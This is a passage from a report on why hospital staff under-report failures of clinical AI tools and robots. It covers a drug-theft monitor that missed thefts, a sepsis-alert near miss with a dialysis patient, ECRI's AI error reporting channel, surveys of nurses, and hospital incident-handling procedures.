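The hospital audited his records for the four months only after this. It found about five occasions when drugs were missing and Sentri7 had not raised a flag, along with other discrepancies between the drugs dispensed and the drugs recorded as discarded. According to the board's order, the system should also have flagged these discrepancies. Staff had no sign that the software was failing. Colleagues had noticed only that the nurse seemed sick or drugged, and without their report the hospital might not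 have done the audit.

People who know the software disagree about the cause:

- The nursing board's order describes Sentri7 as being in its "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. Kristy Drollinger, a Wolters Kluwer executive who did not discuss Erlanger itself, said that the software has no such phase, because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a new hospital's past data.
- Terri Vidals, a specialist in drug theft and the founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error. Detecting missing drugs is "the most basics of basics for this software", she said, and she thought there was probably more to the story.
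- Jacob Smith, the pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said that in his experience such software works well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

Vidals's doubt is reasonable. Someone at the hospital could have set the program up wrongly or overlooked a flag, and the order summarises an investigation of the nurse, not a technical examination of Sentri7. But her explanation and Smith's could both be true if, for example, the hospital had not properly connected the operating-room records to the program. About 700 hospitals use the Sentri7 family of programs, which can include the theft monitor. A wrong setting might affect only Erlanger, but if the software is poor at detecting theft in operating rooms, every hospital that relies on it there is at risk of missing thefts.

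The number of missed thefts is also uncertain. The nurse was stealing daily by June, so he must have taken fentanyl many more than five times. He may have recorded most of the stolen drug as discarded, in which case the figures would have balanced and the software would have had little to detect. The audit found a gap on five occasions, but that count can't be used to work out what share of the thefts the software missed.

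The software had looked much better in a 2022 study. Researchers ran it on two years of records from ten hospitals, including those of 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. It identified all 22, from one week to 18 months sooner than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. The study counted only thieves whom people had already caught, so it couldn't show how many others the software would miss.

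No rule required anyone to report the software's failure. Hospitals must tell the US Drug Enforcement Administration about stolen drugs, but the report is confidential and does not have to mention AI. The three drug-theft experts the journalists interviewed had never seen such a failure made public before. Wolters Kluwer said it remained confident in its software but would not discuss Erlanger. The hospital declined to comment, and its spokesman said in March 2026 that its lawyers were still debating "whether this is something we want to talk about at all".

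### A sepsis alert and a dialysis patient

In the second case, a nurse recognised the danger immediately. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis.

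The charge nurse told Hart to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. According to an earlier account in the Manila Bulletin, the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of fluid immediately. The instruction was a normal response to the alert, because fluid raises blood pressure and delay in treating sepsis can be fatal.

Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove much extra fluid, and he warned that a large dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and prescribed dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

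The alert may have been correct, since the woman could well have had sepsis. The danger came from a standard instruction that did not account for her kidneys and from a senior colleague who treated the alert as settling the matter. An engineer who checked only whether the software had detected sepsis might have found no malfunction. Hart also had to override the charge nurse's order as well as the software's warning, which was harder than rejecting a message on a screen.

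The account is limited as evidence because it relies on Hart's memory of events some years earlier, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Nobody can know whether the fluid would have harmed the woman. Hart was lucky that a physician was close enough to hear the argument.

If Hart was right, the episode was a near miss, and US device law did not require the hospital to report it. The patient's outcome was good, but the protocol could have produced the same order for the next dialysis patient unless someone changed it. Scientific American's account doesn't mention any report or change to the protocol.

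Complaints inside a hospital can end a tool's use without a formal report. The same article describes BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis Health began trying in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said that its alerts were vague and that checking them often turned up nothing. She also said that nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Alerts that only waste nurses' time would not normally meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, so another hospital considering the sensor could easily be unaware of these problems.

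### ECRI's channel for AI errors

On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) asked US clinicians and health-care organisations to report AI errors, malfunctions and near misses to its Problem Reporting Network. ECRI has run this free and confidential service for medical devices and other technology since 1972. The new AI channel covers any AI tool that may have contributed to an error or put a patient at risk, including errors that staff caught in time. Hart could have used it to report the sepsis alert, and a nurse could report an AI scribe that left out an allergy, whether or not the law treats the tool as a medical device.

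ECRI's clinicians and engineers assess and investigate each report, then tell the sender what they found. This is more useful to the sender than a ticket closed without comment. If they identify a wider risk, they issue a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. As an outside investigator, ECRI can't immediately stop a ward from using a tool, so staff also have to tell someone in their own hospital.

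The reporting channel has produced almost no public results. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said at a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November that reports had begun to arrive, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). The article does not include the number of reports or describe any of the errors.

A survey that ECRI published with the August announcement suggests that many errors will never be reported through the channel. The 124 respondents were mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small and ECRI has not shown that it is representative, but the share who were unsure is striking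 because people in these jobs normally handle a hospital's incident reports.

Even if the channel received many reports, it would have the same problem as the TruDi reports, since ECRI would know how many errors people had reported but not how often staff had used each tool without trouble. A separate project could help. Schabacker said the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part, and he gave no timetable.

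## Surveys and interviews: why staff report a malfunction or stay silent

ECRI can investigate only the errors that people report to it. A nurse who notices a malfunction and tells nobody usually leaves no record of that decision, so researchers have to ask staff what they do and why. Staff tend to describe their own behavior favorably. In *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, a survey of about 250 US physicians, 67% said they would be likely to report an adverse event involving a drug or device to the FDA. Only 49% thought the average physician in their specialty would be likely to do so, so some were probably overstating their own willingness.

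### The managers who were unsure

Of the 124 respondents to ECRI's survey, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong, and 35% were unsure. If the other respondents judged correctly, the true share is between 31% and 66%, depending on how many of the unsure group had encountered a wrong output. But some respondents may have believed a wrong output or objected to a correct one.

Most respondents were safety and risk managers, who may rarely see a draft note or a risk score themselves and may depend on colleagues to mention problems. Those who did see the output may not have been able to judge it. The tools respondents encountered most were AI scribes (37%), whose omissions are very hard to spot for anyone who was not at the consultation.

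Staff are unlikely to report an output they only half suspect, so the number of reports depends on both how many errors there are and how recognisable they are. Suppose a tool produces 200 wrong outputs a month, and staff recognise 30% of them and report one in ten of those they recognise. The hospital receives six reports. If an update doubles the number of errors but halves the share that staff recognise, the hospital still receives six. If training instead doubled the share of the original errors that staff recognise, the hospital would receive 12, even though the tool had not changed. A safety manager would also have to check a sample of outputs to interpret the count.

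About 11 respondents (9%) said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. If they were all among the 31% who had recognised a wrong output, more than a quarter of that group knew of an error with such consequences. But people remember consequential errors better than trivial ones, so this is weak evidence of the share of errors that have consequences.

People who use the tools themselves may see more mistakes. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 65% of health professionals in a 2026 Philips survey said they corrected misinformation generated by AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between 31% and 65% is only weak evidence that users see more mistakes. Staff who correct an output also may not report it.

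### What 202 nurses told Black Book

In the Black Book poll of August 2026, 38% of nurses felt safe overriding AI and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. According to TechTarget, 33% said they were less willing to report a near miss. A near miss can be a nurse's own slip, such as a dose given late, so some of these nurses might still report a faulty alert. The poll measured willingness to report and did not count actual reports.

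TechTarget's article leaves out how Black Book found the nurses and how many it approached. If Black Book had drawn them at random, the 33% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The bigger risk is that nurses annoyed by AI were more likely to answer.

Black Book Research also has a commercial interest in this market, because it ranks companies that sell clinical AI. Its announcement of one such ranking, *Black Book Announces 2026 Converged Clinical AI Platform Category and Market Assessment* (2026), mentions sponsorship and report licensing, though the firm says that neither affects a company's place. This interest doesn't obviously favour harsh results about AI, but a striking result brings publicity whether it is good or bad for AI.

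The same firm's larger survey suggests that clinicians also use workarounds when no AI is involved. In Black Book Research's *Clinicians Have Become Healthcare's Human Middleware* (2026), 80.7% of 1,919 clinicians used at least one workaround every day, such as keeping unofficial task lists. Only 55.7% had any exposure to AI in their clinical work, so at least a quarter of all respondents used daily workarounds without such exposure.

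Elsevier's annual survey had a larger sample, with 692 nurses among 2,757 clinicians. According to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*, 41% of the nurses used AI at work, 42% considered AI tools trustworthy and 46% said their employer provided adequate training. The respondents came from 118 countries, an average of about six nurses per country, so the results are a poor guide to any one health system. These results cover use, trust and training, so they cannot be used to check Black Book's figure on near misses.

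### Who answers for the error

Staff may hesitate to report a malfunction if they expect to be held responsible for it. In April, a panel of nursing leaders convened by the American Nurses Association (2026) named unclear accountability and liability among the main risks of AI in care decisions. Hospital policies often don't settle who is responsible. The research firm Ipsos polled 152 nurses and 203 physicians in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, the company that makes the theft monitor at Erlanger. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, 36% of the nurses and 21% of the physicians knew of a published policy on generative AI where they worked. Of those who did, 22%, or about 6% of everyone polled, knew of one that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools.

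*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the US policy research centre AI Now Institute, argues that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. As evidence, it cites a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United and the Scientific American article about Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluid to a dialysis patient.

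Their own evidence comes from eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a later workshop with about 60, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United. Mills Rodrigo's *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes the union as more critical of AI than other US unions.

The AI Now Institute is also openly critical. In *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, it says it aims to "interrogate" the use of AI in health care. *AI Comes for Nursing* opens with a fictional nurse whose bad shift combines the experiences of several real nurses. HCA Healthcare, whose scheduling software the report examines, objected that comments from 16 union members were not a reasonable way to measure the software's effects. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common the nurses'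 experiences are.

The focus groups still help explain how a complaint can fail to reach anyone. HCA uses its scheduling software, Timpani, in more than 130 hospitals, and in one case it reportedly left an intensive care shift badly understaffed. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his site could change the published schedule. He said a team in Nashville controlled it, and staff could contact the team only through the Timpani app. HCA replied that nurse leaders in its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it. The accounts may differ because ward staff don't know that nurse leaders have this power.

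Alex, a nurse in Nevada, said that a remote monitoring system had replaced his hospital's sitters, who had each watched one patient at risk of falling. A single worker, who Alex believed was in Oregon, watched patients in five facilities, and Alex did not know how many patients that was in total. If such a system missed a fall, a nurse on the ward would struggle to tell whether the equipment had failed or the worker had too many patients to watch.

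Nurses also complain that they are responsible for patients but cannot control the tools' output. In the union's 2024 survey, 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024), so a patient's record may contain a score that the responsible nurse believes is wrong. Scientific American writes that nurses "still carry the risk" when alerts misfire.

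Most interviews with nurses about robots concern machines they were not yet using. For *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022), Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues held focus groups with 16 German nurses about a planned robot for repositioning patients. Some feared that employers would use data from the robot to monitor their work and hold them accountable. Another expected pressure to use the robot because it had cost so much, and such pressure could also discourage complaints about it.

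In *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?* (2024), El-Gazar, Abdelhafez and colleagues interviewed 16 nurses in Egypt, whose concerns included maintenance, reliability and unclear roles. In *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, Trainum found similar worries about safety and ease of operation in 15 earlier studies, all done before the robots were developed. These studies are evidence of what nurses expect, but nobody in them describes being blamed for a real robot's error. The Berlin experiment is closer to such a case, because about half of its care workers held both themselves and the robot responsible for a failure that the researchers had staged.

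### Evidence from other kinds of incident

Research on why staff under-report problems with ordinary medical devices is older and broader than research on robots and AI tools. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* is a 2015 systematic review of 30 studies. Its main themes were personal attitudes, awareness of the reporting system, the organisation's culture and feedback to staff. Studies of medication errors, drug reactions and accidental contact with blood provide further evidence, though a nurse may treat a needle injury quite differently from a wrong risk score.

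The table lists seven influences on reporting, with the kinds of evidence for each.

| Influence | Evidence from AI or robots | Evidence from other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a malfunction | Experiments with planted errors | A few device studies; surveys on medication errors |
| Time | A poll on workload; one scribe pilot | Surveys of doctors and nurses |
| A known channel | A poll on AI policies; field studies and focus groups | Surveys, interviews and a review of drug-reaction reporting |
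| Blame | The Berlin experiment; focus groups about a planned robot | Surveys and interviews in several countries |
| Fear of retaliation | Individual accounts | Surveys of nurses |
| Feedback after reporting | Field observations | Reviews, surveys and interviews |
| Monitoring by the same system | One poll; focus groups about a planned robot | Surveys on fear of a bad appraisal |

Recognition is the only one of the seven for which the evidence on AI comes from controlled tests of working clinicians. For the other six, the strongest evidence is extrapolated from other incidents or is little more than opinion.

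### Recognising a malfunction

Most research on under-reporting starts after somebody has recognised an incident. Only one of the 30 studies in the 2015 device review concerned recognition. With AI, staff fail to recognise many errors. The doctors tested by Biro and colleagues missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. They had to correct drafts but did not have to file reports. Because staff can't report an error they haven't seen, the experiment sets an upper limit on reporting.

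Staff must also think the error is worth reporting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a scoping review, includes a survey by Mrayyan and colleagues of 229 nurses in Jordan. Only 52.8% were confident they knew what counted as a medication error, and 51.5% thought an error had to be serious before they should report it. By that standard, a nurse who had already corrected an AI scribe's omission would have no reason to report it, even though the scribe might make the same omission for the next patient.

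Staff may also be unsure what caused a failure. In *Challenges to Reporting Medical Device-Associated Adverse Events*, an Indian study, doctors described teaching hospitals where staff often could not tell a user's error from a device's malfunction. AI makes this harder when the same request produces a good note one day and a bad one the next.

### Time and a known channel

Lack of time is among the most common reasons staff give for not reporting. In the survey of US physicians, 68% gave it as a reason they might not report an adverse event. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* covers 232 nurses who had under-reported such exposures. Of these, 37.9% said a long or complicated process had strongly influenced them, and 36.2% said the same of being too busy to leave their clinical duties.

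AI may add to the pressure. In the Black Book poll, 55% of nurses spent more time checking or correcting AI output, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. A shorter reporting form may not be enough. Most physicians in Taylor's scribe pilot rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested, although each rating took a median of 38 seconds. But they were rating good notes as well as bad ones, and might have made more effort to report a dangerous error.

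Many staff also don't know where to send a report. Among the US physicians, 68% gave not knowing how to report as a reason, the same share as for lack of time, and 55% said they might not know that they should. More of them would report to their own health system (85%) than to the FDA (67%), perhaps because they know whom to ask there. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a review of 44 studies, found that almost all of them identified gaps in staff knowledge, awareness or training, and concluded that these gaps were the main barrier.

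Knowledge of reporting channels varies by profession. In the Indian study, senior nurses and administrators could describe the internal route for device reports, while many doctors, interns and junior pharmacists could not name the national monitoring scheme. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*, based on interviews in Israel, also describes how doctors and nurses differ in their awareness of reporting and engagement with it. If doctors elsewhere know the channels less well, malfunctions in tools that mainly doctors use, such as AI scribes, could be under-reported for that reason alone.

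The few cases involving AI and robots fit this pattern. Luke and the Danish postal worker were both motivated to speak up, but Luke could contact the scheduling team only through the app, and the postal worker, whose scooter the robot kept hitting, complained to the wrong department.

### Blame and retaliation

Fear of blame was the most prominent barrier in the Indian study, where doctors often saw reporting as a way to assign responsibility that did little for safety. Mansouri and colleagues surveyed 251 critical-care nurses in Iran, in a study also included in the scoping review of acute-care nurses. About half had experienced an error, and most of those had not reported it, for reasons that included fear of blame, demotion and financial penalties. In *AI use in diagnostic care*, ECRI ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for 2026, and a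 culture of blame eighth.

How important blame appears depends partly on how researchers ask about it. The 232 nurses who had under-reported blood exposures rated each reason separately, and fear of being blamed or judged careless ranked highest, with 44.8% rating it very or extremely important. When they had to choose a single main reason, 32 chose the long or complicated process, 29 chose fear of blame and 29 chose not knowing how or where to report. Removing only the fear of blame would leave most of these nurses with another obstacle.

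Blame also seems to matter less when the reporter is obviously not at fault. This may be why lack of knowledge is the main reason found for not reporting drug reactions, which can follow a correct prescription, while fear of blame is so prominent in research on errors and injuries. A nurse who finds a delivery robot stuck in a corridor has done nothing wrong but may not know whom to call. A doctor who finds that an AI scribe invented an examination in a note they signed last week has to admit to signing it if they report the error. If the same pattern holds for AI and robots, fear of blame would suppress reports about scribes more than reports about robots, though no study described here has tested this.

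Staff may also fear being punished for complaining, even when nobody blames them for the malfunction. Of the nurses who had under-reported blood exposures, 42.2% gave great weight to a possible effect on their appraisal, contract or promotion. In the union's 2024 survey, 60% of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The nurse who described the Moxi robot trapping a colleague in a lift would speak only anonymously.

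These accounts of fear and distrust don't establish that employers have punished staff for reporting a faulty tool. But nurses have to decide whether to report based on how they expect their employer to respond, so they may stay silent even in a hospital that would have welcomed the report.

### Feedback after a report

In the Israeli study, interviewees' concern with follow-up appears as the question "What happens with my report?" Staff in the 2015 device review said they would report more often if they received timely feedback on what the hospital had done. Feedback on the outcome also appealed to 55.2% of the nurses who had under-reported blood exposures. Staff were predicting their own behaviour, so the true effect may be smaller. The 2015 review found no relevant studies of how hospitals resolved device incidents, so it is hard to tell how often there was any outcome to tell staff about.

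The evidence on robots comes from a few field observations. The technician in Aabenraa often let queues of robots clear on their own, so staff who had called him could have concluded that he had repaired the robots or that calling was pointless. A brief explanation of the queue would have helped them recognise a real breakdown.

Intermittent failures make feedback more difficult. If a technician reruns an AI scribe and gets a correct note, they may truthfully reply that they could not reproduce the error. A nurse may take this as disbelief and not report the next one. The technician could instead say that the fault may come and go and ask for more examples, but none of these studies compared the effects of different replies.

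### Being monitored by the same system

AI tools can deter staff from reporting a malfunction in a way that a broken bed or thermometer doesn't, because the tool's log may also record what staff did. Suppose a risk alert fires an hour late and a nurse wants to report it. An analyst investigating the report would open the log, which shows when the alert appeared and also when the nurse opened the chart, recorded the vital signs and called the doctor. If the nurse was slow to do any of these things, the analyst could end up investigating the nurse as well.

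In the Black Book poll of 202 nurses, 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, 71% said that individual activities could be traced to a nurse, and 51% said that managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. Some 56% said that managers treated AI output as objective despite missing context. A nurse with such a manager might expect the manager to trust the AI output over the nurse's account.

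TechTarget presents the reluctance to report near misses as a result of these pressures, but the poll is weak evidence that the pressures cause it. Nurses who distrust their managers might both feel watched and avoid reporting, whatever software the hospital used. A stronger study would compare the number of reports from similar wards where managers do and don't use AI data in appraisals. The German focus groups support the idea that nurses fear this use of data, but those nurses were discussing cameras on a robot that was not yet in use on their wards.

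Monitoring may also affect the records. In the same poll, 52% of nurses said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags. If nurses record tasks at the times the software expects, the log becomes less accurate, and analysts need it to find the failures that nobody reports.

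## Hospital procedures for failures and whether they work

A hospital can make reporting easier by deciding in advance who receives complaints about a tool, who replies to them and what staff use in the tool's place. British and American organisations have published guidance on this for AI since 2025. Most of it is expert opinion, and there is much stronger evidence for the problems it addresses than for the remedies.

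### What a ward does when it suspects a tool

Suppose a nurse sees a low risk score for a patient who is sweating and breathing fast. A full response has seven steps, drawn here from several guidance documents and from ordinary incident practice:

1. **Make the patient safe.** The nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor, whatever the score.
2. **Switch to the manual method.** The ward scores its patients by hand until someone has checked the software.
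3. **Preserve the output and version.** Someone saves the screen, the time and the software version before a restart or update erases them.
4. **Tell a named owner.** The nurse contacts the person responsible for the tool, or a duty manager who can reach that person at night.
5. **Warn other units.** The owner tells every ward that uses the same score.
6. **Decide on withdrawal.** Someone with the authority to do so keeps, restricts, pauses or removes the tool.
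7. **Tell the reporter the result.** The nurse learns what the investigation found, even if it found nothing.

The second step depends on staff knowing when to take over. Guidance from the University of York recommends setting limits on an AI tool's authority in advance. If the tool crosses a soft limit, staff get a warning that they may soon have to take over, and the tool must never cross a hard limit. For example, a tool that calculates a risk score could show a warning when one blood test is missing and withhold the score when three are. Withholding the score would make an otherwise silent failure visible, provided that the software counts missing tests before it replaces them with normal values.

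The third step matters because a technician who tests last week's error on this week's software may find nothing wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) tells UK departments to keep an inventory of each product's current version and the year they installed it. UK law already requires this for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. For AI scribes, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests asking the supplier how long the product keeps the audio, the transcript and the final note.

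### Duke Health's protocol

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, handles AI failures through the incident system its staff already use. The incident form has a flag for AI. When someone selects the flag, a clinical reviewer for AI and a monitor from the central AI team join the usual review. Both work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, who are accountable for its deployment.

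The clinical reviewer records the event's severity, root cause and potential for harm, even when nobody was harmed. The two owners then carry out the remedy, and the most serious events go to the leaders of AI governance. Having both clinical and technical reviewers could have helped with Adam Hart's sepsis alert, where the danger came from the standard fluid order rather than the software.

Complaints that aren't about safety events, such as a tool not fitting the ward's routine, go into a separate register. Dashboards show the number of issues and safety events by tool, severity and location. Duke normalises these counts, which presumably means adjusting them for how much staff use each tool. If so, the hospital has the usage figures that were missing from the TruDi reports.

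The flag works only if the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that staff may not know this and may attribute an event to something else. Some health systems therefore have a specialist review any report that might involve AI.

The published steps for handling a flagged event don't include telling the person who reported it what the review found. The description also omits the number of flagged events and how long repairs took, so it can't show whether the protocol works. Economou also works for Duke Health's AI governance programme, so the account comes partly from the people who run the system.

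### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025. CHAI works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. The two British documents are narrower, covering medical imaging and AI scribes.

| Guidance | Monitoring | Reporting |
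|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Regular local checks, more often for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions | Internal incident system; voluntary, confidential reports to an independent body |
| Royal College of Radiologists | A named person in charge; regular audits; extra vigilance after updates or new scanners | Internal incident system and the national regulator, whether or not the supplier also reports |
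| NHS England | Audits of notes, using data that the hospital collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer | Internal incident system, which feeds a national one; the regulator if the scribe is a medical device |

The Royal College counts events that almost caused an injury as adverse incidents. A British radiology department that followed the advice would therefore tell the regulator about near misses that a US hospital has no legal duty to report. The US guidance favours voluntary reporting because its publishers think a regulatory burden could stifle innovation.

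NHS England wants users to review and approve an AI scribe's output before anyone acts on it. The Royal College wants staff trained to recognise when to question or override an algorithm. Neither document covers Hart's situation, in which a senior colleague orders a nurse to follow the tool.

The Royal College also provides a sample audit for software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Auditors compare the AI's findings with the radiologists' reports, and an expert settles the disagreements. Unlike counting the tool's alerts, this can find collapsed lungs that the AI missed. It won't find those that the radiologist missed too.

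Hospitals have to choose their own thresholds for action. The college gives the example of a targeted review if disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8%. In audits of 100 cases each, a rise from three cases to eight could well be chance, but in audits of 1,000 cases each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same percentage rise. A small hospital that copied the percentages without considering the number of cases could end up investigating random variation.

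CHAI published more detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026, according to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training but does not validate individual AI products. A nurse in a certified hospital therefore can't assume that the AI risk scores used there have been certified.

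In a commentary on the playbooks, the blogger p4sc4l argues that telling staff to escalate to a governance committee isn't enough without named recipients, timelines, someone with authority to suspend the tool, and feedback to the person who raised the concern. This is one blogger's opinion, but it fits the experience of the Danish postal worker whose complaint went to the wrong department.

Many hospitals may also lack the staff to follow the guidance. TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl* covers a 2026 survey of more than 60 senior technology leaders at medium and large US health systems. Only 4% said they had enough IT resources to sustain the oversight that their AI suppliers required. The survey is small and comes from an industry report, but it left out small hospitals, which probably have even fewer specialists.

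### Evidence for the main safeguards

Before buying a tool, a hospital can test how staff perform when the tool's output is wrong. The Ohio State researchers used their version, Joint Activity Testing, in their experiment with nursing students. Testers choose some cases in which the AI does well, some in which it does moderately well and some in which it fails, then report staff performance separately for each group.

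They separate cases where the tool is right from cases where it is wrong because an average can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose staff judge 80% of cases correctly without a tool. With the tool, they judge 90% correctly when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong in one case in 20, their overall accuracy rises to 86.5%. A hospital that saw only this figure might buy the tool without learning how badly staff do when it fails.

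In AI Frontiers, the researchers report that every such test they have run revealed significant vulnerabilities, and that organisations used the results to accept, reject or invest further in a tool. They don't name the organisations or say how many tools were rejected. They acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than testing the software alone. Their experiment is good evidence that these tests can find problems, but it doesn't show that hospitals that use them harm fewer patients.

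Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025) also recommend realistic testing in their narrative review, *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*. They argue that conventional software tests miss errors that arise only when clinicians use the technology under the pressure of real care. They consider failing to tell users what to do about an error a safety problem in itself.

**Training with planted errors** lets staff practise on wrong output without endangering a patient. The Royal College recommends it, but this recommendation is expert opinion. The trial by Choudhury and colleagues is discouraging, since participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite feedback after every case. However, they may have improved towards the end, which the average wouldn't show, and the trial wasn't designed as training. A fairer test would be to train half of a hospital's nurses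 with planted errors and, several months later, compare how many new errors each group caught.

**Report buttons** let staff report problems more quickly. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for output that seems inaccurate or strange. The best evidence for report buttons is the anaesthesia alert that a hospital fixed within hours because users clicked the feedback link. But this was a single, obvious error, and there was no comparison with a similar hospital that lacked a link.

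People who work with robots back the use of **dedicated robot support staff**. The technical manager at Odense estimated that he could solve most problems by phone. Staff whom Ren and colleagues interviewed about telepresence robots described lack of technical support as one of the barriers. The researchers deliberately chose staff closely involved in the project, and they did not measure whether more support reduced breakdowns. A hospital could judge whether a support worker was worth the salary by comparing, before and after the appointment, how long robots stood idle and how much time other staff spent freeing them.

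A hospital can also send every alert from a system to **a mediating nurse**, who checks the patient's record and calls the ward if the warning seems right. This report has no outcome figures for the role, so the case for it here rests on reasoning. A nurse who sees the whole hospital's alerts is more likely to notice a rise in false alarms than a ward nurse who sees a few a month. Missed alarms would still go unnoticed unless wards told the mediator about patients who deteriorated without a warning. An evaluation would have to count both the false alerts the mediator stopped and the true ones held back by mistake, and measure the delay added by the extra check.

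The guidance on **drills for working without the tool** also rests on expert opinion. NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations in any field to test their response plans for AI incidents. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to prepare a substitute workflow before a tool goes offline. A ward could test its substitute workflow by hiding the risk score from staff for a shift, while an observer can still see it, and recording how many patients receive a manual score on time. Nurses who have never worked without the software might do worst.

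### How hospitals decide to withdraw a tool

Joyce and colleagues recommend deciding, before a tool goes live, on safety thresholds and a plan for pausing or disabling it. The Royal College suggests that a rise in disagreement or a fall in sensitivity might lead to closer monitoring or temporary suspension. The withdrawals that executives have described publicly were mostly less orderly, and several had little to do with safety.

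Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI navigator that advised patients where to seek care. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it sent people to urgent or emergency care when another setting would have suited them better. A tool that sends nearly everyone to emergency care will miss few emergencies, so a hospital that counted only missed emergencies could have judged this one safe.

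The University of Kansas Health System replaced its first AI scribe partway through a project because it didn't work as intended, according to HealthTech's *Proving the Value of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The article doesn't explain what was wrong with it. The project began with only 25 clinicians, which probably made the change easier because few had come to depend on the first scribe. The health system later reported saving each physician two hours a day.

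Hospitals have also dropped AI tools for other reasons. City of Hope, a Californian cancer centre, stopped using a commercial documentation tool over data security and privacy concerns. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the seller had suggested. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, lists AI fall cameras at the Renown health system among the tools that hospitals dropped. The list also includes products that patients ignored and products that Epic's own software made redundant.

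Hospitals also keep tools that disappoint them. John Muir Health in California continued AI pilots that had unexpected results and poor adoption because the suppliers kept improving the products in response to feedback. That can be sensible, but waiting for promised improvements can also delay a decision indefinitely. Sudipto Srivastava of Montefiore Health System in New York said of health-care organisations, "We're really good at addition, we're really bad at subtraction," in *The AI investment strategy for health systems*, published by Becker's Hospital Review.

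Whether a hospital withdraws or keeps a tool is therefore weak evidence of whether the tool is safe. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Tech investments health systems are scrutinizing in 2026*, the chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana said that the add-on tools under review there "did not fail", but that their cost became clear only after the hospital counted the work of supporting them. None of the executives in the 2025 article said that a report from ward staff had led to a withdrawal. Such reports may have played a part, but the article gives nurses little reason to think that reporting a faulty tool gets it removed.

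### The dispute over human review

Most hospital procedures rely on staff to check what the AI produces. Critics say this shifts the blame for an error to people who had no realistic chance of detecting it. Wells and Park argue that the rapid, haphazard introduction of AI is reorganising nurses' work in ways that pose significant risks to nurses and their patients. In their opening story, a fictional nurse has to check AI-drafted summaries and orders for errors on top of her other work.

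The experiments with planted errors support the critics' doubts about detection. Joyce and colleagues, who see value in clinical AI, also warn that human review can fail because of automation bias.

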